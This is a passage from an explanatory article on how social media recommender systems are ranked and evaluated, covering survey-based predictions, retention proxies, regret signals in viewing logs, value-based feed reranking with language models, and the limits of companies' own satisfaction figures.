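| Plus how well the video matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| Plus how likely the user was to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

A five-point improvement from one answer about one video is surprisingly large. This may be partly because people who open an app every day will say they are likely to return regardless of what they have just watched. Such an answer gives information about the person but not the video, so it would help little in choosing which of two videos to show. The model already had 28 days of each person's past activity, which should have captured much of this habit, though perhaps not a plan to delete the app soon.

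Answers to the question about interests, which is almost the same as the one on Reels, did not reliably improve predictions of whether someone would return. This is compatible with Meta's claim that ranking by the Reels question improved retention, because hundreds of slightly better-matched videos can make someone a little more likely to return even if a single answer doesn't help predict whether they will.

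The live system raises a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76 and lowers it if the chance is below 0.38. It doesn't adjust scores for videos in between, because those predictions are too uncertain. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%, much larger changes than the change in retention. Bakhshi and colleagues say that 14 days is too short to establish a long-term effect on users.

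### Training on what happens later

Training the model on whether people return, instead of on survey answers, is difficult because people watch a whole evening of videos before the next day's visit, and each video has very little influence on whether they come back. If 80% of users return the next day and a better ranking would raise this to 80.1%, a company would need about 1.3 million people in each group of an A/B test to get the typical random error down to half of that difference. The company would then learn whether that one change to the ranking worked, but not which videos were responsible.

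Reinforcement learning tries to divide up the credit. A network called a critic estimates V, the future reward to expect from a user in a given state, where the reward might be the number of later visits. Each ranking then gets credit for

r + γV(after) − V(before)

where r is any immediate reward and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If the expected number of later visits rises from 5.0 to 5.2 after a session, the system gives the session credit for roughly 0.2 visits without waiting for them to happen. The credit is only as good as the critic's estimates, and these come from logs in which keen users see different videos and also return more. One earlier video service that used this approach raised retention by 0.053% to 0.063%, according to Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*.

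Companies can also look for a quicker measure to stand in for retention, but correlation with retention is a poor way to choose one. Suppose that 10% of users write comments and return on 90% of days, while the rest return on 60%. If commenting causes the difference, a change that doubles the number of commenters should raise the average by 3 percentage points. If commenters return more often only because they are keener users, the change may do nothing for retention, or reduce it by filling the feed with arguments. A company can check its past A/B tests to see whether the changes that increased commenting also increased retention.

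According to Cunningham and colleagues, there is no agreed way to find the weights in a value formula that would maximise retention. Experiments give trustworthy results, but they must be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from logs are more precise but biased by differences between users. Workshop participants broadly agreed that actions involving effort or intent, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, are worth more for retention than quick ones.

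The short-term effect of a ranking change can even be the opposite of its long-term effect. Facebook removed several quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. A company that decided after three or four weeks would have made the wrong choice in both cases, at least for long-term activity on its service. A proxy that past experiments support can also stop working once the ranking is optimised for it, because creators start to produce whatever raises it. Even a perfect proxy for retention would be weak evidence that users benefit, since people can return to a service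 every night out of habit.

### Clicks that people regret

Some researchers look for signs of regret in the log itself. Zou and colleagues use "hesitation" to mean being unsure whether a recommended item is interesting, and "tolerance" to mean continuing with an item after finding it uninteresting. They surveyed members of a Chinese community of software developers, and 94% of the 5,556 people who gave valid answers had hesitated over a recommendation. In a second survey of 2,879 people, 59% said they felt annoyed, or felt their time had been wasted, when they had explored something at length and found it uninteresting. 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening, but that is a prediction, and people often keep using services that annoy them.

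Zou and colleagues then tested new training labels on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. A click counted as fully positive only if the user watched a larger share of the video than they did on average. They treated the other clicks as tolerance. They relabelled these clicks as negatives in two tests and kept them as weak positives in two others, with less weight the further the viewing fell below the user's average. In each test, 80,000 people received the new ranking for a week.

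| Label for tolerated clicks | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Negative, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak positive, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak positive, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

In three of the four groups, people came back more but spent less time, as you would expect if the new ranking wasted less of their time. But the daily results vary a lot, from −1.82% to +2.70% in group 3, and the paper gives no margins of error for the averages. Retention was higher on 21 of the 28 days across all groups, which makes a real gain fairly likely, though no single group's results establish one.

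It is less clear that the labels detect regret. Most people watch less than their own average on a large share of videos, whether or not they regret anything. If someone opens a recipe video for the oven temperature, finds it in ten seconds and leaves, the video has served them well, but the view gets the tolerance label. A frightening health video watched to the end gets a full positive label, even if the viewer regrets it. The new labels also make the training more like predicting long views, which many services already do, and that alone could explain the gain.

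The researchers also found that Taobao shoppers who often clicked on products without buying or saving them were more likely to be less active the following week, as measured by number of clicks. Much of this could be regression to the mean, since people who click unusually often one week tend to click less the next, whatever they felt about the products.

### Instructions and stated values

Users can also tell a service what they want, but few do. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of their users used any ranking control apart from following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on an option to hide like counts on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people want like counts hidden, since both depend mostly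 on the default.

Written instructions could be far more informative than a button press. "My tests came back fine, so please stop showing me videos about this illness" gives a reason and a change of circumstances that watch time could not reveal. A language model could use the sentence to lower the scores of videos about the illness. Workshop participants liked the idea but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. They also pointed out that the language model would need enough information about each post to apply the instruction. Their discussion was speculative and included no test results. Instructions would also go out of date, and most people would probably not remember to withdraw them.

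More evidence exists for reranking by the values people say they hold. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate how strongly each post on X expresses each of 19 values, from 0 to 6. A user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

score = Σ w_j v_j

where w_j is the user's weight for value j and v_j is the post's rating. Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A post about helping a sick neighbour, with a 5 for caring, scores 5. A boast about a promotion, with a 4 for achievement and a 3 for power, scores 2 − 3 = −1 and ends up below a football result that expresses none of the three. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than one person's ratings typically differed from other people's.

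In one experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one ranked by X and the other by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the second version in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Everyone who saw a feed ranked by the preservation of nature recognised it, but people did no better than chance with one ranked by avoiding upset to others. This experiment and the team's other one, in which people chose the weights themselves, measured whether users could recognise a value in the feed. The researchers did not have people use the new feeds over several weeks or test whether they were better off with them.

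The scoring rule also gives a post that attacks caring for others a 0 for caring, the same score as the football result, so a user who values caring highly can't use that weight to push such posts down. The method only reorders posts that X has already selected for the "For You" feed, so if X's earlier stages leave out a friend's post about volunteering, raising the weight on caring can't restore it.

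Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) offer a longer list in *Alexandria*. They began with 145 values from six published frameworks, removed those that a language model could not judge from a single post, and merged those that usually appeared together. This left 78, which users can turn up or down in their X feed through a browser extension. In an experiment with 257 people, those given the full list could express what they wanted more precisely than those given the values from one framework. In 81.2% of cases, the language model agreed with human raters about whether a value was present. As with the 19-value system, the tests mainly measured control over the feed, and users could get exactly the feed they intended but find it dull a week later.

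### What a company's own satisfaction figure can prove

In Meta's A/B test, the new ranking led users to give more high survey ratings. Users were assigned to the ranking at random, so the rise didn't come from happier people choosing it. But Meta had trained its model to predict answers to the same survey question, so the test shows that the company raised the answers it aimed to raise. A different question might have produced a smaller gain or none.

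Companies also choose which question to ask users, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a platform can try different wordings until an innocuous one justifies a change it already wanted to make. They cite former Facebook employees who said the company picked "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company could have honest reasons for demoting false posts and still mislead people by presenting the decision as something users had asked for.

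A satisfaction rate can rise when nobody is more satisfied. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 views last long enough for a questionnaire like EASQ's to appear, and 450 of those viewers, or 75%, are satisfied. A new ranking then shows videos whose faults are easier to spot, so 50 of the 150 dissatisfied viewers swipe away before the question appears. The rate becomes 450 out of 550, or 82%. Those 50 viewers spend a few seconds less on a bad video, which is a much smaller improvement than the higher rate suggests.

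Better ratings for single videos do not necessarily make people happier with the service. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. In one comparison, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the change. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. Staff at the workshop agreed that most ranking changes have no detectable effect on overall satisfaction. Such averages can hide effects on particular people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills up with diet videos.

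A company could get more convincing evidence by asking people from both groups of the A/B test a question it had not used in training. It could ask them some weeks later, and try to reach those who had stopped opening the app.
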